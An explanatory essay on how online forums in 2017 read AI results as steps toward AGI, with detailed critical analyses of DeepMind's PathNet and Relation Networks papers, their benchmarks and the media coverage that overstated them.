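# Reading AI milestones as steps toward AGI: the online forums of 2017 and how to judge a single result

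## What happened in AI in 2017 and where people discussed it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at about human level or above. Nobody had built one in 2017, but some readers saw several of that year's research results as steps toward it and debated them on public forums, often within hours of publication. Five cases deserve a close look. Three came from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company: PathNet, which reused parts of one network across several tasks; Relation Networks, which answered questions about how objects in a picture relate; and the pair AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games without human examples. The fourth is a program that beat professionals at the video game Dota 2, built by OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. The fifth combines two language results, Google's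 Transformer and OpenAI's "sentiment neuron", whose importance few readers saw at the time.

### The terms

People have never agreed on where AGI begins. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), observes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. He also separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs that predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. "Superhuman" thus means only that a system scores above a stated human baseline on a stated test, and we can't infer from that how it would do on any other test. A system is narrow if its makers trained it for a single task or family of tasks, however well it does them.

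The systems in all five cases were neural networks or relied on them. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the total to the next layer. To train a network to label photographs, researchers feed one in, compare the output with the correct label, such as "cat", adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this millions of times.

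A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. A famous one was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, scored by the share that a program mislabelled. Benchmarks become less useful as systems approach a perfect score. In March, Clark (2017) was already writing of "the end of ImageNet" in *Issue 35* of his newsletter, Import AI.

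When correct labels aren't available, researchers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes instead of showing correct answers. For example, a program learning an Atari game receives its points as the reward and must find by trial and error which moves earned them. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the program improves by playing copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength. Transfer learning means using what a system learned on one task to learn another faster or better, as when a network that already recognises animals needs fewer X-rays to learn to spot a fracture. Transfer matters to the AGI question because a system that must learn every new task from scratch is effectively a collection of narrow systems.

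### The year's main results

- January: AlphaGo Master, a DeepMind program, beat top human players of the board game Go 60–0.
- January: Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals.
- 30 January: DeepMind researchers posted the PathNet paper.
- April: OpenAI described its sentiment neuron.
- May: AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, in Wuzhen, China.
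- May: Google announced AutoML, software that designs neural networks.
- May: *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a large survey of machine-learning researchers.
- June: DeepMind researchers posted the Relation Networks paper.
- June: Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention is All you Need*, introduced the Transformer and tested it on translation.
- August: OpenAI's program beat professionals at one-on-one Dota 2.
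- August: DeepMind and the game company Blizzard opened StarCraft II to AI researchers.
- 18 October: DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero.
- October: Sabour, Frosst and Hinton posted a paper on capsule networks, a design that takes the brain as inspiration.
- 5 December: DeepMind posted the AlphaZero paper, a date that *Truth From Zero?* (2017) confirms.

Contemporaries ranked these results differently. For *The biggest AI stories of 2017*, Axios asked researchers for their picks. Andrew Ng judged that Libratus had required much more innovation than AlphaGo, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks chose the hype around AI, citing a television advertisement in which the American football league boasted of its machine learning. Fast Forward Labs' *Highlights of 2017* (2017) mentions capsule networks first. DeepMind's own review, *2017* (2017), features AlphaGo Zero prominently but does not mention PathNet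 or Relation Networks, both of which outside writers had presented as groundwork for AGI.

### The forums and their readers

Reddit is divided into topic forums called subreddits, where members post links or text and others vote and comment. The subreddit r/singularity is named after the technological singularity, a supposed point at which AI improves itself too fast for humans to foresee what follows. Many members came to the idea through books. In a later thread started by yottawa, several said their interest began with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, some of them twenty years earlier. The forum was small. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity* estimates that it gained about 5,000 members in 2017, while The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning* gives 106,000 for the more technical r/MachineLearning. The current description of r/MachineLearning directs people who want to discuss AGI to r/singularity.

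According to TechFeed's *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, 2016*, r/MachineLearning served everyone from veteran scientists to beginners. One of the favourites in KDnuggets' *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, March* (2017) was a guide for beginners, "A Super Harsh Guide to Machine Learning". For *Tweeting AI* (2017), Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati collected posts from r/MachineLearning and two similar subreddits between November 2016 and March 2017. More than half were questions, and the largest topic, at 23 percent, was careers in data science, so everyday discussion there had little to do with AGI.

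But the same forum also let readers question the people who had built a system, in exchanges that could come close to public peer review. KDnuggets' *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) pointed readers to a question session with two members of the AlphaGo team, David Silver and Julian Schrittwieser. In the best-received question, a user called gwern asked why the training had been so stable when similar methods tend to collapse. Silver credited the program's search through possible moves. A researcher who had been working on almost the same algorithm gave a much longer explanation and reported what happened when his group left out one component or another. Gwern still complained that the published paper contained no such experiment on stability.

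LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI. Its members tended to ask what a result implied for some larger hypothesis. Three days after the AlphaGo Zero announcement, Yudkowsky (2017) applied the result to his old dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over how abruptly AI might overtake humans, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*.

People with no special stake in AGI also discussed AI online. Hacker News, run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, drew programmers and founders. Slashdot, an older technology site, put reader comments under short summaries of press stories. Under Slashdot's *DeepMind's Go-Playing AI Doesn't Need Human Help To Beat Us Anymore*, commenters joked about whether the program had feelings, and one carefully corrected a claim about which earlier version had lost by which score. People on futurist forums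 were more excitable. On the site of Orion's Arm, a collaborative science-fiction project, iancampbell (2017), in *The Singularity is near*, linked to a news story about Google's AI-designed AI, and the first person to reply admitted hoping for immortality.

One of the better arguments of the year took place on MetaFilter, a general-interest discussion site, in the thread *I, for one, welcome our new robot Go masters* (2017). A member called lastobelus saw AlphaGo Zero as a "canary", a sign that the age of AI had begun. Another, dilaudid, replied that Go has simple rules and a computer can tell who won, whereas a translation program cannot check its own work without a huge body of text. Lastobelus complained of moving goalposts. Dilaudid was right that the two problems differ, but the need for text proved less of an obstacle than dilaudid implied, because language models made their great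 advances by training on huge bodies of it.

### From paper to thread

A result usually first appeared as a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) or a post on a laboratory's blog. Many preprints went to arXiv, a free public server. According to Synced's *Viral Post Highlights ‘Toxicity Problems’ in the Machine Learning Community* (2020), 56 percent of papers published in 2017 appeared there. Researchers and enthusiasts then shared the link on Twitter, newsletters summarised the result, a journalist wrote about it, and somebody posted the article or the paper to a forum.

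Manikonda and colleagues offer some evidence about the Twitter stage. They compared 33,000 ordinary accounts that tweeted about AI in February 2017 with 30 people on an IBM list of AI influencers. Other users retweeted 63 percent of the ordinary accounts' posts at least once, against 35 percent of the influencers' posts, and Manikonda and colleagues conclude that expert messages spread less. But the influencers' tweets averaged more retweets, 39.6 each against 19.4, because a few were retweeted extremely widely. Also, not everyone on the list was an expert in the usual sense. It included Elon Musk as well as Alec Radford, who worked on the sentiment neuron.

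News could travel the whole route in minutes. On 18 October, Uberdude (2017) linked DeepMind's blog in *AlphaGo Zero*, a thread on a Go players' forum, at 10:12 a.m. by the forum's clock. Twelve minutes later, another member had skimmed the paper and was describing its findings on standard opening sequences. At 10:35 Uberdude linked a version with full game diagrams, then pointed to game files that someone had just put on Reddit. MetaFilter's thread opened at 11:19.

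Retelling results did more harm than discussing them quickly. *Progress in AI seems to be accelerating*, a mailing-list message, took its account of AlphaGo Zero from a Slate article and cited a paper in *Nature* for the acceleration. That paper describes a Go program and does not measure AI progress in general. Fanatical Futurist (2017) covered the PathNet preprint under a headline about AGI arriving much earlier than expected, and got the preprint's date wrong by ten days. Vice was more careful with two DeepMind papers on relational reasoning, calling them groundwork for general AI but adding that the researchers were "not there yet". Such qualifications were easily lost in later discussion because many people commented before reading. In the comments on *Onward to the Singularity*, a TechPowerUp editorial about AutoML, one participant said they had "finally" read an article and learned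 that the AI in question had not created its own language.

Newsletters put fewer steps between a paper and its readers, because their writers usually worked from the papers. Clark accurately introduced AlphaZero to his subscribers as one algorithm for three games, but he also interpreted it as a sign of "the generality of these neural network-based approaches".

### The singularity from inside

The habit of adding up papers predates 2017. In June 2016 a LessWrong member posted a comment in *Open thread, Jun. 13* (2016), the forum's weekly place for short items, that is a fine specimen of the genre. It lists five papers from DeepMind:

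- a network with a separate memory that learned new symbols from a handful of examples;
- an extension of reinforcement learning to continuous control;
- a reward for exploration, which brought progress on the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge;
- a training method that improved on DeepMind's earlier ones;
- a network that learned the learning rule itself.

The commenter called learning from few examples one of the "holy grails" on the way to general AI and admitted to "getting a little bit concerned". Someone in a chat room had asked whether the singularity might look like this from the inside. The commenter had replied by asking how the world would look different if this were not the singularity, and neither of them knew.

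It is a good question, and they failed to answer it. If they cannot name anything they would expect to see only in a world without an approaching singularity, they have no grounds for treating five papers as a sign of one. The list was also selective, since all five papers came from one laboratory and reported successes. Clark's advice about a different system, that it is "always worth looking at both the successes and failures", would have helped.

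One reply suggested that in a real singularity, AI would be solving practical problems instead of academic ones. Another member responded that it already was. Google was moving its translation service to neural networks, and DeepMind had cut the electricity that Google's data centres used for cooling by 40 percent. The member added that corporate research normally appears in print before it changes anything outside the company, as happened with the Unix operating system at Bell Labs. This second point has held up well, but it shows only that a lack of products was weak evidence against the singularity and doesn't provide evidence for it.

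*Deepmind Plans for Rat-Level AI*, a 2017 LessWrong post, argued in the same way from DeepMind's publication list, and suggested that if an AI could do everything a rat can within a couple of years, much earlier forecasts would be justified. A sceptic pointed out that a computer can simulate Atari games and Go perfectly and so generate unlimited practice, which most real problems do not allow. In the forum's earlier thread on *AlphaGo*, a member had objected that this sort of argument proves too much, because when programs beat professionals at checkers and chess, people could equally have declared search the foundation of intelligence and the rest engineering.

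Learning from a handful of examples later became possible with large language models, which took a different path from the memory network on the 2016 list. The commenter had picked an important milestone, but the paper they chose for it mattered much less.

### Limits of the forum record

Much of this discussion is lost or survives only in part. An archived copy of the AlphaGo question session holds the top 200 of 488 comments, some of them deleted, so it favors comments that voters liked. Threads from r/singularity in 2017 are hard to recover, so LessWrong and MetaFilter may be overrepresented in the history. The surviving text can also differ from what commenters read. About forty minutes into the MetaFilter thread, a moderator corrected the opening description of how AlphaGo Zero worked, after the earliest commenters had already responded to the original.

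Votes are a poor substitute for a survey. In the Reddit sample that Manikonda and colleagues collected, the median post had 7 votes and the most popular had 4,196, and the data did not distinguish experts from anyone else. No post had any down votes. This is more likely to be because Reddit had stopped publishing separate down-vote counts in 2014 than because of the nature of the subreddits, which is the explanation Manikonda and colleagues suggest. According to EncycloReader, Reddit's voting has also been criticized for encouraging echo chambers. People also vote for what amuses them. On MetaFilter, a one-line joke about an AI turning everything into paperclips received 74 favourites, while an explanation of the training method several paragraphs long received 19.

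A quoted comment shows that somebody held a view on a certain day, but not how many others shared it. A lack of replies is no easier to interpret. Zarncke (2017) shared Google's AutoML announcement on LessWrong in June, in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, and nobody replied.

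## PathNet, January 2017: a paper that named AGI in its first sentence

PathNet attracted readers interested in AGI partly because its authors presented it as work toward AGI. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2017) begin the abstract of *PathNet* by saying that for AGI "it would be efficient if multiple users trained the same giant neural network", and they call their system "a first step in this direction". The system was a small network that learned one task and then a second. It often learned the second faster than a new network would have, but the gains were less consistent than the paper's averages suggest, and the authors did not try a third task.

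### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network that has learned one task usually forgets it while learning another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because both tasks rely on the same weights. If a network learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains only on cars and lorries, the new training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on vehicles, even when this makes the network worse at telling cats from dogs. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task* (2018), Serrà, Surís and colleagues consider solving this problem an important step towards more general AI, since a general system should be able to learn many tasks in sequence and remember them all.

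One remedy is to mix old examples into the training for each new task, but this requires more training as tasks accumulate. Another is to freeze the old weights. DeepMind's progressive neural networks, from 2016, kept the first network fixed and placed a second one beside it, which could use the first one's outputs. This made forgetting impossible, but the system grew with every task, and its designers had to decide in advance how the old and new parts connected. PathNet also froze old weights, but used an automatic search to select which old parts to reuse for a new task, within a network of fixed size.

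### How PathNet works

A PathNet consists of layers of modules, and each module is itself a small neural network. Only a few modules in each layer are active at a time, and the list of active modules is a path. In the version for recognising digits, there were three layers of ten modules, and a path could include up to three modules per layer. Nine numbers between 1 and 10 were therefore enough to specify a path. Training on task A and then task B went as follows:

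1. The algorithm creates 64 random paths.
2. It picks two of them at random and trains each briefly on task A, using 50 batches of 16 images. Each path's score is the share of these images that it classifies correctly.
3. It replaces the losing path with a copy of the winner, then gives each of the copy's nine numbers a one-in-nine chance of shifting by up to two places. The copy thus differs from the winner by about one module.
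4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the network classifies task A's training images perfectly.
5. It freezes the weights on the best path and resets all other modules to random values.
6. It creates 64 new random paths and repeats the process for task B. The new paths can run through frozen modules and use their outputs, but cannot change their weights.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of tournament selection, a technique from evolutionary computing. The tournament determines which weights to train, and gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights gradually, trains them. Paths share modules, so training one path also changes every other path that uses those modules.

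Without the reset of unused modules in step 5, PathNet transferred no better than ordinary fine-tuning, in which a network that has learned task A continues training on task B. The authors also had to limit the number of modules in a path. More adjustable weights give a better score, so evolution would otherwise have expanded the path to cover the whole network.

For video games, 64 copies of the program played in parallel, each training its own path by reinforcement learning. After ten games, each copy compared its total reward with those of up to 20 others. If any of them had done better, it replaced its own path with a slightly altered version of the best one. In this version the frozen path from the first game always remained active during the second, which made the system more like a progressive network.

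### What the experiments found

Fernando and colleagues compared PathNet with two simpler procedures, learning from scratch and fine-tuning. Both used a single fixed path of the maximum size and no tournament.

The easiest tasks came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task was to tell two digits apart, such as 5 and 6, in images the researchers had covered with random specks. In the Atari experiments, PathNet first learned Pong, River Raid or Seaquest and then one of twelve other games, which makes 36 pairs. Three games in Labyrinth, a 3D environment, provided six more pairs.

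| Experiment | From scratch | Fine-tuning | PathNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: rounds of training to learn both tasks (lower is better) | 195 | 229 | 167 |
| Atari: average relative score (higher is better) | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| Labyrinth: average relative score (higher is better) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.26 |

The relative score is the average reward over the whole training period, divided by the reward of a network that learned the game from scratch. A score of 1.33 means a third more reward during training, which isn't the same as learning the game in a third less time.

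The averages for the games depend heavily on two pairs. PathNet scored 6.86 on Robotank after learning River Raid. Without that pair, its Atari average falls from 1.33 to 1.17, and fine-tuning's falls to 1.05. In Labyrinth, PathNet scored 2.95 on a game about reaching a melon after learning one about collecting apples and avoiding lemons. Without that pair, its Labyrinth average is 0.93, which is worse than learning from scratch. The authors attribute most of the Labyrinth gain to this pair.

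Learning one game first often hurt performance on the next. PathNet did worse than a network learning from scratch in 11 of the 36 Atari pairs, and on Star Gunner it earned between a quarter and half as much reward as that network, whichever game it had learned first. Fine-tuning did worse in 16 pairs, so PathNet reduced the problem.

PathNet also had more chances to do well. The Atari scores come from the best run in a search over training settings, which included 243 runs for PathNet but only 45 for each alternative. Even if two methods are equally good, the best of 243 runs will usually beat the best of 45. The comparison on the apples-and-lemons game was fairer because it averaged the results across all the settings tried, and PathNet came out ahead there.

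It is also unclear how much of the gain came from transfer. The alternatives had no tournament, so PathNet's advantage over them includes any benefit from the tournament itself. For Labyrinth we can separate the two effects, because the authors also trained PathNet on each game from scratch. Trained that way, it scored 1.25 on the melon game and 1.10 on the apples-and-lemons game. After first learning the third game, which involves tagging opponents around a chasm, it scored only 1.05 on each, so the earlier training had made it slightly worse. The digit experiment raises a similar doubt, because PathNet's speed-up there did not correlate with how many old modules it reused. Fernando and colleagues infer that PathNet could identify when reuse would help, but we would also expect no correlation if something other than reuse produced the speed-up.

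The best evidence for transfer comes from an experiment that tested PathNet on a task with and without earlier training on another. The tasks were CIFAR, a set of small photographs of objects, and SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. After a fixed amount of training, PathNet reached 25.5 percent accuracy on SVHN when it learned that task first, and 35.7 percent when it learned CIFAR beforehand. Its accuracy on CIFAR was 35.3 percent when it learned that task first and 39.8 percent when it learned SVHN beforehand. These scores are low, and the authors note that a network of this type and size is generally too weak for such images. They also give no result for fine-tuning, a simpler method, so we can't tell whether it would have done as well.

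None of this tested the arrangement in the paper's first sentence. The network was "fairly small" (40 modules in the usual Atari version), not giant, and it did not have multiple users. PathNet never learned more than two tasks in a row, and the authors had not yet addressed learning several at once. The digit network would soon have run out of free modules, because three tasks with no modules in common could freeze nine of the ten in every layer.

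### From "first step" to "breakthrough"

Szymkowiak (2017) put the verdict in the headline, *DeepMind just published a mind blowing paper*. Griffin (2017) went further in *Google DeepMind publishes breakthrough Artificial General Intelligence architecture*, the Fanatical Futurist article that misdated the preprint. He quoted the abstract accurately and correctly explained that PathNet learned a second task faster, but the excitement came from what he added.

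| | Fernando and colleagues | Griffin |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to AGI | "a first step" towards a network that many users train | a "breakthrough" architecture and DeepMind's attempt to be first to AGI |
| Size | "a fairly small network" | "thousands of other 'sub' neural networks" |
| Arrival of AGI | no date | possibly the late 2020s, instead of the mid-2030s |

Griffin in effect moved the date by five to ten years because "now DeepMind have a plan", although the paper contains no plan for building AGI. A network that learned pairs of Atari games was no reason to choose the late 2020s, though that date may still prove right.

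*PathNet* made this reading easy. Its first sentence is about what would be efficient in an AGI project, and no experiment in the paper bears on it. Researchers can reasonably state a long-term aim, and here the aim explains some of the design, such as freezing old modules so that one user's training can't damage another's. But an abstract presents aims and findings in the same confident tone, so a journalist can quote the aim accurately and still leave readers thinking it is a result. The sentence also opens the abstract in Google's listing of the paper for GECCO 2017, a conference on evolutionary computing, so it wasn't just a slip in a hasty preprint.

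### Longer sequences of tasks

Serrà and colleagues soon ran the test that was missing. They trained PathNet and other methods on eight image-recognition tasks in random order, repeated this ten times, and measured how much each method lost compared with a network that learned all the tasks together:

forgetting ratio = (A − R) / (J − R) − 1

Here A is the method's accuracy on a task, R is the accuracy of random guessing, and J is the accuracy of the network that learned the tasks jointly. A ratio of 0 means no loss, and −1 means the method does no better than guessing. For example, if guessing gives 10 percent, joint training 90 percent and the method 70 percent, the ratio is 60/80 − 1, or −0.25.

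PathNet averaged −0.09 after two tasks and −0.17 after eight. It freezes what it has learned, so it can't forget. Its score fell instead because it learned later tasks less well as free capacity ran out. After eight tasks, its results also varied more between runs than any other method's. It still did better than most methods. Ordinary training fell to −0.66, and elastic weight consolidation, another DeepMind method from 2017, fell to −0.25. BrainStation's *DeepMind Advances Artificial Intelligence with Memory-Solving Algorithm* had announced elastic weight consolidation as a solution to the problem. Serrà and colleagues' own method had the best result, −0.06.

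The experiment also shows why two tasks are too few. A method called "learning without forgetting" scored −0.14 after two tasks, not far behind PathNet, but −0.80 after eight. A later survey, *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022), lists the two-task evaluation as a limitation of PathNet.

Researchers who continued with modular networks ran into two further difficulties. Freezing protects old skills but also prevents new learning from improving them, as *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (2020) acknowledges of its own method. Searching for paths also takes a lot of computation. *A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning* (2023) points out that testing each path requires training a network, and the number of paths grows rapidly. With four layers of ten modules and four active modules per layer, as in the Atari version,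 there are almost two billion possible paths. Doubling the modules in each layer raises that to about 550 trillion.

The closest successor was Google's *muNet* (Gesmundo and Dean, 2022), which cites PathNet and also used evolution to decide which frozen layers a new task should reuse. Unlike PathNet, it started from a large image-recognition network already trained on a huge set of photographs. On ten varied image tasks, it was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than fine-tuning and used 47 percent fewer parameters (adjustable weights) per task. *Multipath agents for modular multitask ML systems* (2023) describes a related system that handled more than a hundred tasks, all of them image classification. This work extended the idea well beyond two tasks, but not to anything like general ability.

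### Pathways and the general models of 2026

In 2021, Google's *Introducing Pathways* set out a plan for a single model that could do "thousands or millions of things" and would activate only small pathways for each. Its similarity to PathNet in name and design suggests an influence, but the announcement does not mention PathNet and names two other Google systems as examples. Philipp Koch, in a chapter of *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), calls PathNet and Pathways "deceptively similar".

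The system Google built under the name Pathways was different again. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) describes software for coordinating computations across thousands of chips, and does not cite PathNet. Google used the software in 2022 to train PaLM, the Pathways Language Model, which had no separate path for each task. According to *Transformer models* (2023), PaLM had 540 billion parameters and a typical Transformer design with some extensions.

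Some recent models do activate only part of themselves at a time. One version of Gemma 4, Google's 2026 family of open models, uses about 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text. *Primers • Gemma 4* traces this technique, called mixture of experts, to a different paper of January 2017, by Noam Shazeer and others at Google. Fernando and colleagues cite that paper as sharing their motivation, so PathNet is at most indirectly related to today's models. The methods also differ substantially. In a mixture of experts, a small network learns by gradient descent which modules to use for each token, and all the modules train together. PathNet chose modules by tournament, once for each task, and then froze them.

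General models also learned their range of skills in a way that mostly avoids the problem PathNet addressed. PaLM trained on a mix of web pages, books, code and conversations totaling 780 billion tokens, instead of learning one subject at a time. Serrà and colleagues had worried that learning many tasks at once might cost too much at scale, but companies were willing to pay for it. Fernando and colleagues had thought it plausible that AGI would require many users to train one giant network. Today's giant networks have many millions of users, but the companies that own them do nearly all the training.

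## Relation Networks, June 2017: a superhuman score on a reasoning test

Four months after the PathNet preprint, other DeepMind researchers published a network that outscored people on a test of visual reasoning. In *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) introduced the Relation Network, a component that lets a larger neural network compare things in pairs. They called the ability to reason about relations "central to generally intelligent behavior". Their gain was much larger and clearer than PathNet's, and the test was carefully designed, but it was set in a tiny artificial world. Networks of this kind did far worse, sometimes no better than guessing, when researchers changed the shapes or rules.

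### The CLEVR test

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) designed *CLEVR* to stop systems from passing by exploiting accidental clues. Earlier tests used questions about photographs, and the wording often gave the answer away. If people mostly ask "What covers the ground?" about pictures of snow, a system can answer "snow" without looking at the picture. The name stands for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning. It also refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people watching him.

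To remove such cues, Johnson and colleagues had a computer generate both the pictures and the questions. Each scene contains three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. A program picks one of 90 kinds of question, fills in the details, and works out the answer from the same list of objects used to draw the scene. An easy question might be "How many red things are there?" A harder one is "What size is the cylinder that is left of the brown metal thing that ..." The set has 100,000 pictures and almost a million questions, but only 28 possible answers: yes, no, the numbers from 0 to 10, and the names of the sizes, colours, shapes and materials.

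CLEVR still allowed some shortcuts. If a question concerns the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere, and the front half of the picture contains only one purple cube, a system can find it while ignoring the sphere. A network that read the questions but never saw the pictures still got 46.8 percent right, so zero is the wrong baseline for CLEVR scores. Johnson and colleagues also warned that accuracy on CLEVR "is not an end goal in itself", because someone could write a program specially for this small world that would be useless outside it.

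### How a Relation Network compares objects

The simplest version has a short formula:

RN(O) = f( Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) )

O is a set of objects, and oᵢ and oⱼ are any two of them. Both f and g are small neural networks. The network g takes a pair of objects and produces numbers that describe how they relate, Σ adds these numbers over all pairs, and f turns the total into an answer. For question answering, g also receives a coded version of the question.

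For example, a scene might contain a red cube (A), a blue cube (B) and a green sphere (C), and the question might be "How many other objects have the same shape as the red cube?"

1. The module forms all nine ordered pairs: AA, AB, AC, BA, BB, BC, CA, CB and CC.
2. It applies g to each pair. Suppose that training has led g to output 1 when the first object is the red cube and the second is a different object of the same shape, and 0 otherwise. Only AB gives 1.
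3. It adds the nine outputs, which makes 1.
4. The network f converts this total into the answer "1".

In the real system, g produced 256 numbers for each pair, and training determined what they represented. But the designers had already decided that the module would compare every object with every other, using the same g each time. An ordinary network receives all three objects at once and must learn the comparison separately for each pair of positions. Santoro and colleagues acknowledged this advantage, writing that the capacity to compute relations is "baked into the RN architecture without needing to ...". Building in the comparisons was sensible engineering, but because the network didn't discover that questions about relations call for them, the result is weaker evidence that neural networks were learning to reason by themselves.

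Pictures do not come divided into objects, so the system first passed each one through a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters. This produced an eight-by-eight grid. The module treated each of the 64 cells as an "object", whether it contained a whole cube, half a cube or bare background, and compared 4,096 pairs. Doubling the grid's width and height would raise the number of pairs to 65,536.

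### The scores

Santoro and colleagues trained their network on 699,989 questions about 70,000 scenes and tested it on new scenes from the same generator. The best comparable system had been a stacked-attention model, which processes the picture in several rounds and learns which parts to focus on. They reported both its published score and the score they got after retuning it. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

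| Type of question | People | Stacked attention, as published | Stacked attention, retuned | Relation Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 92.6 | 68.5 | 76.6 | 95.5 |
| Counting | 86.7 | 52.2 | 64.4 | 90.1 |
| Whether something exists | 96.6 | 71.1 | 82.7 | 97.8 |
| Comparing numbers | 86.5 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 93.6 |
| Naming an attribute | 95.0 | 85.3 | 82.6 | 97.9 |
| Comparing attributes | 96.0 | 52.3 | 75.4 | 97.1 |

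The retuned model is the fairer comparison, and the gain over it was 19 points instead of 27. Retuning also improved results on questions that compare attributes, such as whether a cube and a cylinder have the same material. The published model had scored about as well on these as always giving the most common answer, which made it look unable to compare. Retuning raised the score to 75.4 percent, so poor training was part of the problem. DeepMind's announcement, *A neural approach to relational reasoning* (2017), gives only the published model's overall score of 68.5 percent for comparison.

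The best evidence that the module itself mattered comes from Sort-of-CLEVR, a simpler test that Santoro and colleagues made for this purpose. Each picture shows six flat shapes, all squares or circles, each in a different colour. Half the questions concern one shape and half concern relations between shapes. The researchers ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces part of a system to see how much the result depends on it. With the Relation Network, the system scored above 94 percent on both kinds of question. With an ordinary network in its place, it did equally well on single shapes but reached only 63 percent on relations. On questions about the shape of the nearest or farthest object, it scored 52.3 percent, close to what it would get by guessing "square" or "circle" at random.

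The researchers also tested the Relation Network on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of text puzzle. If Sandra picked up the football and then went to the office, for example, the system should answer that the football is in the office. A system passes a task if it gets more than 95 percent right, and the Relation Network passed 18. This was good but not a record, since one existing system had already passed 18 and a variant of it had passed 19. The Relation Network failed the task that requires combining two facts and the one that requires combining three. Its result came from a single training run, and the number of tasks the record-holder passed had varied by more than three between runs.

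### What "superhuman" meant

The human score came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Johnson and colleagues collected answers to 5,500 random test questions and took the majority vote of three workers for each. *Super-human Relational Reasoning (DeepMind)* (2017), a blog post, explains "super-human" as better than an average human, but the network had beaten the majority vote of three people. Human baselines often rest on fewer people than this. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, point out that the official human error rate on ImageNet comes from one person.

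Still, the workers did worst at counting and at comparing numbers, and the network's lead was largest on the latter, at seven points. One question asks for a count of the big purple rubber blocks together with any red blocks that stand in front of a tiny yellow rubber object. A person can understand this perfectly and still miscount. Santoro and colleagues noticed that their network tended to fail when one object largely hid another or when the answer depended on exact positions, and that people found many of the same cases hard. CLEVR also has its own definition of "behind", which depends on the direction of the camera. A worker might judge borderline cases differently, whereas the network had almost 700,000 examples from which to learn the convention.

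The three-point lead therefore probably reflects care and practice more than depth of reasoning. A year later, three of the Relation Network's creators helped build a harder test, which Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) describe in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*. This time the group chose not to give a human baseline. They thought a comparison would mislead because people come to such puzzles without practice while networks train on a huge number of them, an objection that also applies to CLEVR.

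### How people received the result

*Relation Networks*, a blog post from 7 June, quotes two reactions from Twitter. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote, "When something this simple is this powerful, you're probably onto something." Nando de Freitas, who also worked there, called it "one of the most important deep learning papers of the year". The blogger added that the network had improved on the previous best by 120 percent. This is impossible, since even a perfect score would have been only 31 percent higher than the retuned model's.

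Some journalists ranked the work above AlphaGo as a sign of progress toward AGI. Vice called AlphaGo "narrow" AI and the two new DeepMind papers "an important step toward a general AI". But the Relation Network was narrow too. Santoro and colleagues trained a separate system for each kind of task, and the one that answered questions about cubes could not have processed a bAbI story. The design was general only in that engineers could put the same module into many systems. Vice did end with a caution from the Harvard neuroscientist Sam Gershman that superhuman performance on one task "does not imply super-human intelligence". Synced headlined its article *How to Teach Machines to Think Like Humans*, but conceded in the last paragraph that a machine with these abilities could hardly count as intelligent.

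An engineer writing on HackerNoon objected to the "frenzied media coverage" that followed every DeepMind paper. The engineer cited a headline about a neural network that could "make sense of objects around it", and considered it misleading and intimidating to people without a doctorate. The engineer then explained the formula in plain terms, but rounded the network's score up to more than 96 percent. KDnuggets gave the article a silver award for the most viral post of August.

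DeepMind claimed in its announcement that the two new approaches allow networks "to generalise to new combinations of objects". None of these scores could support that claim. Johnson and colleagues had included a test of this ability in CLEVR, but Santoro and colleagues reported no result on it.

### New combinations of familiar things

In that test, all cubes in the training pictures are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. The test pictures swap the two sets of colours. A system that has learned shape and colour as separate ideas should have no trouble with a red cube. The original stacked-attention model's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85 percent to 51 percent after the swap, although it still did well on spheres, which had appeared in every colour.

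*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested the Relation Network and two rival designs, FiLM and MAC, on pictures of five scattered letters and digits, with questions such as whether there was an A to the left of a B. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each character with only one right-hand partner, and the test used all the other pairs. FiLM and MAC made 35 and 14 percent errors on this version, against less than 1 percent when training covered every pair. The Relation Network failed to learn the task even then. Unsuitable training settings could explain this failure, so it isn't clear evidence about generalisation, but it does count against the idea that the module was a ready-made solution to any problem about relations.

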